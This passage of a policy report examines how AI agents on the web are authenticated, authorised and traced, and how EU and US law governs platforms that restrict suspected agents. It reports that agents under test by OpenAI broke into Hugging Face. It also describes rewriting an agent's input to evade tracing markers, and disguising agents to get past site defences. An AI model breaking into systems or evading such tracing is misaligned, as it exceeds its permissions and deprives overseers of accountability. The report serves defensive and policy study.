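Most agents that identify themselves rely on a user-agent string, which is easy to copy, and sometimes on a published list of network addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even an honest agent may need to call itself Chromium if it drives that browser, so that pages display properly. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) notes that sites may punish a bot for what impostors did under its name.

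IP addresses are harder to fake, but they tie an agent's reputation to equipment that its developer often rents. A developer who uses a cloud company's servers shares addresses with the company's other customers, and if she moves to another company, she has to rebuild her reputation. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may already have a bad reputation. She could agree on a password with each site, but that is impractical for an agent that visits thousands of them.

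### How a signed request works

In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to develop a better method. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter covers both crawlers and agents that act for users. The group's main draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, uses a pair of keys, as a passkey does, but the agent's operator, not the user, holds the private key.

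1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file, normally at a fixed path on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software lists the site it is contacting, the web address that leads to the key file, the current time and an expiry time. It signs this list with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
3. The site downloads the key file over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key that the request names.
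4. The site checks that the signature matches and has not expired. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the site could not get the key, "unverified".

An impostor who copies the agent's name can't produce the signature. The site and the operator don't need to have dealt with each other before. Sites recognise the operator by the address of its key file, so the operator can change servers or replace its keys without losing its reputation.

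A valid signature shows only that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether a user authorised the request. If the file is on a domain the marketplace knows is OpenAI's, it can conclude that OpenAI vouches for the key. If the domain is unfamiliar, the marketplace can only link the request to earlier ones signed with the same key.

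The minimum signature covers the site but not the page or the content sent to it. Anyone who captures one can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the technical explainer *web-bot-auth*. The minimum is probably enough for reading camera listings. For an order, the marketplace should require a signature that also covers the page's address and a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.

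If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but a site that has saved the file may keep accepting the stolen key until it next downloads a copy. With the settings in the draft's example, that could take a day.

### Cloudflare's list of agents

A site that has verified an agent's signature still has to decide whether to admit the agent, and many sites rely on Cloudflare's classification. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a "signed agents" category for agents that end users direct and whose requests carry signatures. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first members as ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

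Cloudflare merged this category into its older list of verified bots on July 1, 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an operator must now identify itself reliably, by a signature or by one of two older methods based on network addresses. It must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, keeping its request rate reasonable and not evading site owners' preferences. Cloudflare removes operators that break these rules.

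The list also separates "direct" bots, which only their operator can use, from "intermediary" bots, which many end users can use. Intermediaries create what Cloudflare calls transitive trust, since a site may trust the company that runs an agent without trusting everyone who uses it. If a shopper and a fraudster both send ChatGPT agent to the camera marketplace, their requests carry equally valid signatures. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, but the IETF group has ruled user authentication out of its scope.

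### Credentials that show who authorised what

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that links an agent to its user and states what the user has allowed it to do. The proposal builds on two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, for example so that a calendar can read her airline bookings. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement about who logged in.

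OAuth does not suit agents without changes. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person who is present to consent and a single step from one application to one service. An agent may act hours after its user has left, or hand part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth anyway tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token, so the site can't tell the agent from the user, or to give the agent a permanent key that grants far too much access.

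The proposal by South and colleagues uses three tokens, which are signed pieces of data that a site can check:

- The user's ID token comes from her identity provider, the service she logs in with, and carries information about her.
- The agent-ID token carries information about the agent.
- The delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. The user signs it. It should give an expiry time or an address where a site can check whether she has withdrawn permission, and it can say where to send logs.

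Ordinary language is a convenient way to instruct an agent, but it is ambiguous, and a malicious web page may trick the agent into misreading it. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into a formal list of what the agent may use or change. The user approves the list and conventional software enforces it, so the limits hold even if someone tricks the agent. The software can ask the user again about unusual requests, although people who get too many prompts start approving them without reading.

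A shopping agent might use a second agent to arrange delivery. Under the proposed *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), the site would check each delegation, and no agent could pass on more permission than it has. If the shopper allowed her agent to spend $100, it couldn't authorize the delivery agent to spend $200.

### What an agent ID adds

A delegation token shows what an agent is allowed to do but not what it is capable of. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read text but can't process a specialist's video assessment, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credentials had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

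Alan Chan and colleagues developed the idea of such IDs in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An ID identifies one instance of an AI system, such as a particular session, and gives people who deal with it access to information that could include safety certificates and past incidents. An aircraft's registration similarly identifies one plane and lets an inspector look up its model and history. The marketplace might learn from an ID that an earlier version of an agent had given out sellers' addresses, as Meta's Muse did.

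Information about an agent is only as reliable as whoever supplies it. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an early draft, describes a file in which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A site can verify the keys and measure the request rate, but it has to take the purpose on trust. If incidents are recorded too, somebody independent needs to collect them, and a developer with a bad record must not be able to escape it by registering a new agent.

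### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a shopper wants a used lens and is willing to spend up to $100, including postage.

1. She logs in to her identity provider, registers her agent and approves a rule: one lens from this marketplace, $100 at most, before Friday evening. Her device signs the delegation token.
2. The agent finds a lens for $85 plus $10 postage. It sends the order with the tokens, under a signature that covers the order's content.
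3. The marketplace gets the operator's public key and checks the signature, which shows that the order came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it.
4. It checks that the delegation token names this agent and this shopper, and that she signed it.
5. It compares the order with her rule. One lens for $95 on Wednesday is within it.
6. It asks the identity provider whether she has withdrawn her permission.
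7. It charges the card she has stored and records the order, the tokens, the time and the result of each check.

If the agent then tries to buy a $12 lens cap, the fifth step fails, because the shopper allowed only a lens and the total would be $107. If she changes her mind on Tuesday, the sixth step stops the order. If she later denies having authorised the purchase, the log helps settle the dispute. But no step checks whether the lens fits her camera, so an agent that buys the wrong lens for $95 passes them all.

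The spending limit works here because she allowed only one shop. If she had allowed any shop, the agent could spend $95 at each of two shops, and each would find the order within her limit. When several shops are allowed, someone who sees all the payments has to keep the running total, and card companies and other payment providers are well placed to do that.

| Scheme | How it identifies the agent | How it limits the agent |
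|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (October 2025) | Agents that Visa has approved sign their requests, using the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth | Visa's related service for agents lets cardholders set spending limits |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay (April 2025) | Mastercard registers agents and gives them "agentic tokens", which stand in for the card number | Each token works only for the agent and the uses that the cardholder approved |
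| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (September 2025) | The agent presents "mandates", which are signed records of the user's instructions | The user signs either the exact basket or, if she will be away, the conditions for buying |

Visa and Mastercard decide which agents may take part in their schemes, while Google published its protocol for anyone to use, and it supports cards and other forms of payment. All three concern purchases, so they would not help the marketplace decide whether to deliver 35 questions about shutter count.

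### How far adoption has got

| Proposal | What it can prove | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The request comes from the holder of a published key | The working group adopted the main draft in September 2026; some large companies already use it |
| Signature agent cards | What the operator declares about its agent | Early draft, May 2026 |
| Delegation tokens and OIDC-A | Which user authorised what, and until when | Research proposals from 2025 |
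| Agent IDs | Facts about the system, if someone reliable vouches for them | Research proposal from 2024 |

The IETF group is running late, having planned to send its finished technical specifications for approval by April 2026. *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's cloud business already check the signatures. Agents use them less consistently. According to Edge Network's *Verified AI agents*, Google signs requests from its browsing agent but not from the crawler for its search engine. Arkose's figure of 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions without a verified identity suggests that signing remains rare on the sites it protects.

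Standards for delegation are less developed than those for signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, has a project on software and AI identity at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. According to *AI Identity*, both that project and industry guidelines treat the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation as an obstacle to adoption by businesses. A marketplace can start checking signatures now, but to check delegation, it would have to choose a format that few agents can produce.

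### Tracing agents that don't identify themselves

All these schemes depend on the agent's cooperation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the owner of an uncooperative agent if it runs on a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to find out whose agents they were. OpenAI had the records, but could not have worked out from an outside report which of its many sessions to examine.

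The method connects the two sides with a planted marker. Suppose the camera account starts asking sellers for payment outside the site. The marketplace's abuse team sends it a support message containing an invented reference code and notes the time. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code appears in the model company's logs. The team asks the company to search the sessions from those few minutes, and the company finds the code and the customer account that ran the session.

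The researchers recovered every reference code they planted in conversations when nothing filtered the agent's input. Ordinary processing sometimes loses a code, though. When a language model condensed web pages before the agent read them, the eight most durable kinds of marker each survived more than 60% of the time, but not always.

A fraudster can remove such codes by having software rewrite everything his agent reads, so for this case Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning or style, such as a writing habit. In the conversation test, the investigator secretly drew five habits from a list of 30 and rewrote messages to include them. A session counted as a match if the detector found at least three of the five.

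| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting aimed at the whole list | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The web and hacking figures may be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more to work with. With nine markers per conversation, evasion by targeted rewriting reduced the detection rate from 100% to 84.7%, but it also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. Losing details such as prices and account numbers would probably reduce a fraudster's earnings.

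The false matches matter more for privacy. If 10,000 unrelated conversations are active during the search, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the one real session. A stricter rule in the same study, which required six of nine markers to appear, would cut the false matches to about 20 but miss a fifth of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a ranked list of candidates. The list is a reason to look further, but suspending everyone on it would be indefensible.

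Even a search that finds the right person intrudes on privacy. The model company must keep logs that link what people's agents read to their accounts, and it searches the sessions of everyone active at the time. The investigator doesn't see the unrelated sessions, and the researchers want only authorised parties to make requests, with a record of each. But a government could use the same method to identify a dissident whose agent reads a banned website. Reference codes are much less likely to produce a false match than markers of style, so a platform should prefer them and use either only in cases of serious harm.

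The method can't reach people who run a model on their own computers, so it is best at finding careless owners and criminals who want the strongest commercial models.

### Honest agents enrol and abusive ones don't

A fraudster has no reason to sign his requests unless signing helps him, and then he can sign them too. He can use a well-known commercial agent, whose signature will be valid, or register a new domain whenever a site blocks the old one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

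Identification can still help a platform find abuse, because it removes honest agents from the group under suspicion. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 104,000 marketplace accounts: 76,000 delegated agents, 19,000 abusive agents and 9,000 people. Suppose some of the delegated agents prove who they are and none of the abusive ones do.

| Share of delegated agents that identify themselves | Accounts still under suspicion | Share of those that are abusive |
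|---|---|---|
| None | 104,000 | 18% |
| 2.3%, as in Arkose's data | 102,252 | 19% |
| 75% | 47,000 | 40% |
| 95% | 31,800 | 60% |

At today's level of adoption, signatures barely help the marketplace find fraud, but at 75% adoption they would more than double the share of suspects who are abusive. The honest people and agents still under suspicion would be worse off, because the marketplace would have more reason to restrict them. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is automated or evading anything. People browsing by hand don't sign their requests.

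A signature also gives the marketplace someone to complain to. If a user of a signed agent defrauds sellers, the operator can close that user's account. If the agent presents a delegation token too, the marketplace can block that user without blocking everyone else who uses the product.

### Small developers and gatekeepers

A small developer needs only a web address, a key file and some free software to use the protocol. Getting sites to trust the key is harder. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that Cloudflare's programme requires an application and a minimum volume of traffic, and removes agents whose traffic drops off. A student who writes an agent for herself and ten friends will never have much traffic. The number of new bots that operators submit to Cloudflare each year has also risen about sevenfold since 2023, and PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow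 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* reports that the company is automating its reviews.

Agents that run on a user's own computer have a further problem. If every copy of the program contains the same private key, someone will extract it and impersonate the product. If each user has her own key, sites can use it to track her across visits. The developer could sign requests on its own server instead, but it would then learn which sites its users visit.

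Nottingham records the wider worry that once a standard exists, sites may require every bot to authenticate, which would favour large companies and make new bots harder to introduce. Some participants see finer control over bots as a fair response to the surge in AI traffic, while others fear it will interfere with accessibility tools and personal agents, or protect powerful sites from scrutiny.

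Cloudflare is the obvious candidate for gatekeeper. It employs one of the draft's two editors, runs the best-known list of agents and, together with Akamai, handles traffic for about half of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues measured. It also put its own remote-browser product in the signed-agent category at launch, so it judges its own competitors. A mistaken rejection by Cloudflare could affect a developer's access to a large part of the web, whereas a marketplace's mistake would shut her out of only that marketplace.

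There are reasonable ways to limit this power. Any site can check signatures itself and write its own rules, because the protocol doesn't depend on a central list. Several organisations could publish competing lists. In the working group's charter, the IETF also instructs it to avoid creating bottlenecks and to address effects on the web's openness, though the IETF can't stop sites from all choosing the same supplier.

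The camera marketplace could admit any agent with a consistent signature, without requiring an application, and let it send a few messages an hour. It should tie that allowance to the shopper's marketplace account rather than the agent's key. Otherwise, a fraudster could register 1,000 domains and get 1,000 allowances.

### Anonymous reading

People can usually read a public page about bankruptcy or abortion in an ordinary browser without saying who they are, and they would lose something important if their agents had to name them first. Signing a request doesn't by itself require naming the user. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company, a role or a piece of software, not an individual. Delegation tokens are the greater privacy risk, because the version based on OpenID Connect links the agent to the user's identity. Each check with the user's identity provider may also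 reveal to the provider which site the user is using.

South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative, because they allow selective disclosure. An issuer signs several facts about the user, and her agent reveals only those a site needs. The agent could prove that a real person authorised it to read until midnight without giving her name or age. If the marketplace needs to stop repeated abuse, it could also use the site-specific code from a personhood credential to recognise the same user again without identifying her.

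Cloudflare is also working on an anonymous token called PACT. According to technologyfeedburn (2026), the token attaches to the user's browser and draws on services that already have a genuine relationship with her, while keeping that information private. This may suit an agent that works in her own browser, but it would show only that a person is behind the visit, not what she has authorised the agent to do.

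These techniques hide less about a user when few people use them. If only one small company's agents present a certain kind of credential, a site can guess a good deal about the user from that alone. It may also recognise her by her network address or payment card. This hardly matters for a purchase, since the marketplace already has her name and address. When her agent is only reading public pages, sites protect her best by asking for no credential unless traffic becomes a problem, and then asking for one that doesn't name her.

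### Why honest agents stay undeclared

Proof of identity helps an agent only if site operators want to admit it. Many apparently do. Chen and colleagues sent an unverified copy of Anthropic's software to sites, and Anthropic's verified software received 77% of the pages that the copy had been refused.

Other sites don't want agents at all, and a reliable signature makes agents easier to refuse. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through, but now a bot's category determines whether it gets in, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. For domains that joined on or after September 15, 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements but allows search crawlers. Site owners can change this setting. Until they do, Cloudflare may block a verified shopping agent from a page that a disguised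 agent can open.

Suppose sites detect and stop a disguised agent in 10 of every 100 tasks, but refuse a declared agent in 25. A developer who cares only about completed tasks will disguise the agent, because it will then complete 90 tasks instead of 75. Pattison and colleagues describe the resulting arms race, in which developers evade each new defence and both sides waste effort that could have gone into better services.

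A platform can change this calculation by admitting more declared agents or by catching more disguised ones. If sites refused a declared agent in only five tasks out of 100, the developer would do better to declare it, even if detection didn't improve. If sites refused declared agents as often as before, they would have to stop disguised agents in more than 25 tasks out of 100 to make declaring the better choice. The previous experiments suggest that a detector that good will need constant retraining.

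Admission is therefore the easier place to start, and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity showed that the platform has to act first. The camera marketplace could promise in its terms that a signed agent may read every public listing and send ten messages an hour, and that it will give notice before withdrawing this permission. It could then limit accounts it believes are undeclared agents to two messages an hour until their owners complete a check. It shouldn't ban these accounts, because some will belong to people who aren't using an agent.

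## Give reasons, hear appeals and count the errors

The camera marketplace's lower limit for suspected agents will also apply to some people who have never used an agent. They can get the mistake corrected only if they know about the limit, know why it applies to them and can reach someone who can lift it. EU law entitles most of them to all three. US law largely leaves the matter to the platform, although a bill in the Senate would give the makers of agents a right of appeal.

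### What a platform in the EU has to explain

Article 17 of the DSA requires a hosting service, meaning one that stores what its users provide, to send a statement of reasons to a user it restricts. In the official text, which the Council of the EU (2022) published, the duty covers hiding, demoting or removing content, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending or closing an account. The statement must give:

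- the restriction itself and, where relevant, how long it lasts and in which countries
- the facts behind it, including whether somebody reported the user or the platform acted on its own initiative
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the platform relies on, and why the content breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision

If the platform has the user's electronic contact details, it must send the statement by the day the restriction starts. The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible and must allow the user to use her remedies effectively.

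Recital 55, in the act's explanatory preamble, makes clear that covert measures count. It treats a demotion in rankings as a restriction of visibility and mentions "shadow banning". Unless an exception applies, if the marketplace secretly hides a French camera dealer's listings because it thinks they break its terms, it breaches Article 17 on the first day, even if it is right about the listings.

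The duty to give reasons is less certain for agents. Article 17 covers restrictions imposed because *information* the user provided was illegal or against the terms. If the marketplace suspends a shopper because her agent loaded 400 pages in an hour, it could argue that it objects to her conduct, not to anything she provided. That argument is much weaker if it suspends her because her agent sent 35 messages, since messages are information. But the preamble also excludes private messaging services from the act's definition of an online platform, and it is unclear whether this reasoning extends to an inbox inside a marketplace.

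The marketplace owes the explanation to the shopper, not to her agent. She may never see an explanation that appears only on a page her agent reads, so an email is safer. Recital 77 lets platforms exclude bots and scrapers when they count their active users, if they can do so without extra tracking. That rule is about measuring the platform's size and does not reduce the rights of a customer who shops through software.

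### The exception for deceptive bulk advertising

A platform need not give reasons when the information is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55 describes this as content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. A platform might conclude that it need not give reasons to a suspected bot.

The wording doesn't support that. Bots appear in the recital as one means of spreading the content, and the content must still be deceptive, high-volume and commercial.

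| Account | Deceptive | High-volume | Commercial | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bots advertise a shop that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shopper's agent asks 35 sellers about shutter count | No | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| A fraudster asks one seller to accept payment off the site | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5,000 bots spread a false story about a candidate | Yes | Yes | No | No |

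As the last row shows, the duty to explain applies even to political bots. This may surprise people, because political bots are among those that platforms most want to remove quietly.

The exception also depends on the content, not on what the platform suspects. A platform has to decide before it can be certain, so it may be wrong. If the marketplace applied the exception to every account its automation detector flagged, 82% of the accounts that received no reasons would be honest.

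Leerssen (2024) notes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that judges could read the exception more generously if the duty became too onerous. He thinks the duty is far from that point, because major platforms currently seem to give too few explanations rather than too many.

### Complaints, outside review and automated decisions

Article 20 of the DSA gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform can't decide complaints by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The six months begin when the platform informs the user of a restriction, so they don't begin while the platform keeps it secret.

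Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if she wins. This may suit a seller who has lost her account, but the camera a shopper wanted will have been sold to somebody else long before the 90 days are up, so she needs the internal complaint to work. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from the duty to give reasons.

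Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people against decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similarly significant degree. Closing the account of someone who makes a living from sales on it probably qualifies, while holding a message for ten minutes does not. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

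Many platforms buy their bot scores from a vendor, and the vendor may share these duties. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a marketplace closes every account that a vendor scores above 90, the vendor may have made the decision.

### Mekić, Vandendriessche and the shadowban cases

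On July 5, 2024, the Amsterdam District Court issued the first ruling on shadowbanning under Article 17 that Leerssen knew of. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X, had criticised an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they had trouble finding his account, which had disappeared from X's search suggestions.

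Mekić wrote to X several times. After a month, X sent a general description of its policy that neither confirmed nor denied a restriction. In January 2024 X's lawyers admitted that his posts had triggered one and that X had lifted it after a review. X's software had apparently mistaken criticism of a law against abuse material for the material itself.

X argued in court that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service and that its terms let it change what users could access. The court found that term unfair to consumers and therefore not binding. It also noted that Mekić's followers were a small fraction of X's roughly 64 million users, so it mattered that strangers could easily find the account. X also argued that explaining every such decision would be disproportionate, but the court replied that Article 17 contains no general exception on that ground.

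Mekić represented himself in a small claims procedure and won $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days when X hid him. The court did not decide whether a user could recover damages for the secrecy itself. A Belgian case suggests the sums can be larger. A court in Ghent ordered Meta to pay the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 for wrongfully limiting his visibility without telling him. The facts predated the DSA, so the court relied on the GDPR's rules about automated decisions.

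In both cases the platform restricted a real person, and neither court had to consider an AI agent. The rulings are still directly relevant to a platform that hides a suspected agent, because the duty to explain doesn't depend on why the platform acted.

Leerssen points out that a slight demotion remains difficult to prove. Users' right to obtain their personal data helps. On April 14, 2026, in the data-protection part of Mekić's dispute with X, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to give him extensive access to his data after a temporary automated restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). A shopper who suspects that a marketplace has been hiding her messages can request the same kind of records, and the company normally has a month to answer.

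### Is silent degradation deceptive under US law?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 17. An opponent of covert measures would probably rely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that section.

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and if the misleading claim is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. Suppose the marketplace marks a shopper's 35 messages "sent" and delivers none. "Sent" implies that the sellers can read the messages, and this is material because the shopper may raise her budget when nobody replies.

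The marketplace could answer that its terms allow it to limit suspicious messages and that people know spam filters exist. That is somewhat persuasive when a filter moves a message to a junk folder, but less so when the marketplace falsely marks a message as "sent", because a clause deep in the terms doesn't usually make up for a misleading statement on the screen.

A practice meets the test for unfairness if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A shopper can't avoid a restriction she doesn't know about, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The marketplace would have to show that keeping the restriction secret, and not just imposing it, had prevented fraud.

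In February 2025 the FTC asked the public for examples of platforms that "deny or degrade" access to their services because of users' speech or affiliations. It was concerned with political censorship, not agents. The legal argument would be similar for suspected agents, but it is still untested. Individual shoppers can't sue under Section 5, although many states have consumer laws that allow private claims.

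### The free-speech defence

A social network could reply that it has a constitutional right to demote posts from accounts it takes for bots. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that the First Amendment protects, as expression, a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts in a feed.

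The defence is weaker for private messages. The majority suggested that passing on direct messages might involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, and so might not be expressive. The marketplace would also struggle to claim that it was exercising editorial judgement when it withheld a question about shutter count.

A platform may have a right to hide a post, but that does not let it mislead the customer about having done so. The First Amendment does not protect misleading statements that a business makes to sell its service. A platform that openly says it demotes suspected bots is in a much better legal position than one that tells each user her posts are reaching everyone.

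A duty to give reasons would face a separate challenge in the United States. Both state laws required platforms to explain individual decisions, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether this would unduly burden the platforms' expression. Because platforms make millions of decisions a day, the answer could depend on how much detail the law demands.

Congress has considered such duties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), some members complain that platforms do too little about harmful content, and others that they remove too much lawful content. The *TERMS Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would require written notice before a platform restricts a user for breaking its rules. The notice would identify what the user did, the rule it broke and any appeal. Advance notice is stricter than the European duty and, unlike that duty, would warn fraudsters before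 they are stopped. A fraudster who learns on Monday that a marketplace will block his messages on Tuesday has a day to send more, so the exceptions to such a law would matter a great deal.

### What the AI AGENT Act would change

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act approaches the matter from the agent's side. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, without cosponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. No further action has been reported. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

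Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) description of the introduced bill matches the June discussion draft on the main points: the right to delegate, registration, equal access and review of refusals. It doesn't cover the period for correcting faults or the standard for appeals. Those details come from the June draft, and Warner may have changed them.

The US Senate draft would give every user of a large platform the right to appoint an agent to manage her messages, purchases, posts and settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

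Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* compares such rules with a 1968 decision that required monopoly telephone companies to let customers attach their own devices to the network.

The agent's provider must first register with the FTC, which has 180 days to evaluate the registration. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, presents this as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpers, citing the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) also promises a process fast enough to approve innovative services. Half a year is a long time for a product that has a new version every few months, although the FTC could let providers vouch for themselves under standard terms. A person who runs her own agent counts as a provider, so a student who writes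 one for herself would have to register too.

A platform could refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or an agent whose user has withdrawn her consent. It could also refuse an agent that fails the privacy and security standards which the platform has filed with the FTC. When it relies on those standards, the draft sets out a procedure:

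1. The platform reports the refusal and its basis to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or commercially sensitive details.
2. It sends the provider a notice explaining why the agent failed.
3. The provider has 14 days to correct the fault. The draft prints this figure in brackets, the usual sign that drafters haven't settled it. The platform may keep the agent out in the meantime.
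4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information that the platform submitted.

The procedure would make it much harder to block registered agents secretly. It would also produce public records from which outsiders could count refusals, which today takes an experiment like the one by Chen and colleagues.

The draft's procedure has gaps, though. The notice goes to the provider, so the shopper whose agent has stopped working may hear nothing. She can complain to the FTC that the platform broke the law, but she can't appeal the refusal herself. The draft sets no deadline for deciding appeals. The procedure also applies only to refusals on privacy or security grounds. A product with a million honest users and a hundred fraudsters could be said to facilitate fraud repeatedly. If a platform refused it for that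 reason, the procedure would not entitle its provider to a correction period or an appeal.

Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill has agents use a separate access channel and doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as that user, as the one in *Amazon v. Perplexity* did. Platforms would therefore still have to guess which visitors are those agents. The bill leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

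### What an honest user can show

The laws require platforms to offer an appeal but provide little guidance on how to judge an accusation that a user is an agent. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Such an appeal would be nearly useless to someone wrongly accused of being an agent, because the reviewer would see only the signals that had misled the detector.

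A person can't prove that she has never used an agent. The marketplace should therefore tell her which actions it suspects and ask a question about them that she can answer, such as "Did you send these 35 messages yourself?"

| Evidence | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves the suspected messages with her passkey | She knows what was sent and accepts responsibility for it | She may not have typed them |
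| She repeats the task in a session that the platform records with her consent | Her screen reader, dictation or translation program produces the signals that the detector noticed | It may reveal a disability, and it doesn't show how she worked last week |
| The agent's log of instructions and actions | What she asked for, and whether the agent kept to it | The owner or the agent's maker could alter it |
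| A signed delegation token | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | Few agents can produce one |
| Completed sales and confirmation from past customers | She trades honestly | A new account has none |

The recorded session is the most useful option for someone a behavioural detector has misjudged. If a blind seller opens three listings with her keyboard and the detector flags her again, the reviewer has good evidence that the signal is worthless in her case. The marketplace should offer other options too, since nobody should have to disclose a disability to keep an account.

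The owner of a delegated agent needs a different kind of appeal, because she may admit that software sent the messages but object to the consequences. If the log shows that she asked for a camera under $500 and the agent asked only about cameras, the reviewer can move her to the allowance for declared agents. The draft AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep such logs and give them to their users on request.

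A reviewer can reach more outcomes than guilty or innocent. If a person used no agent, the reviewer should lift the limit and remove any label. If an agent broke a rule without harming anyone, the reviewer can let its owner keep her account and explain how to comply. If sellers have reported requests for payment off the site, the reviewer should decide the case based on the alleged fraud.

Reviewers will tend to trust a detector's score, so they should record their own view of the evidence before they see it. The marketplace should not give an appeal to the person who imposed the restriction. When the evidence is balanced, the decision should depend on how severe the measure is. A doubtful case may justify limiting an account to two messages an hour, but not closing it.

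Fraudsters will appeal too, and their agents can write convincing letters. If all 19,000 flagged abusive agents appealed, spending five minutes on each appeal would take nearly 1,600 hours. The marketplace could first ask appellants to approve the suspected messages with a passkey, and offer another route to people who can't use one. Article 23 of the DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them.

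When an appeal succeeds, the platform should repair the damage as well as lift the restriction. If the marketplace withheld the 35 messages for a week, it should ask the shopper before delivering them, because she may have bought a camera elsewhere. If it showed sellers a note that her account might be automated, it should tell those sellers that the note was wrong.

### How much to reveal

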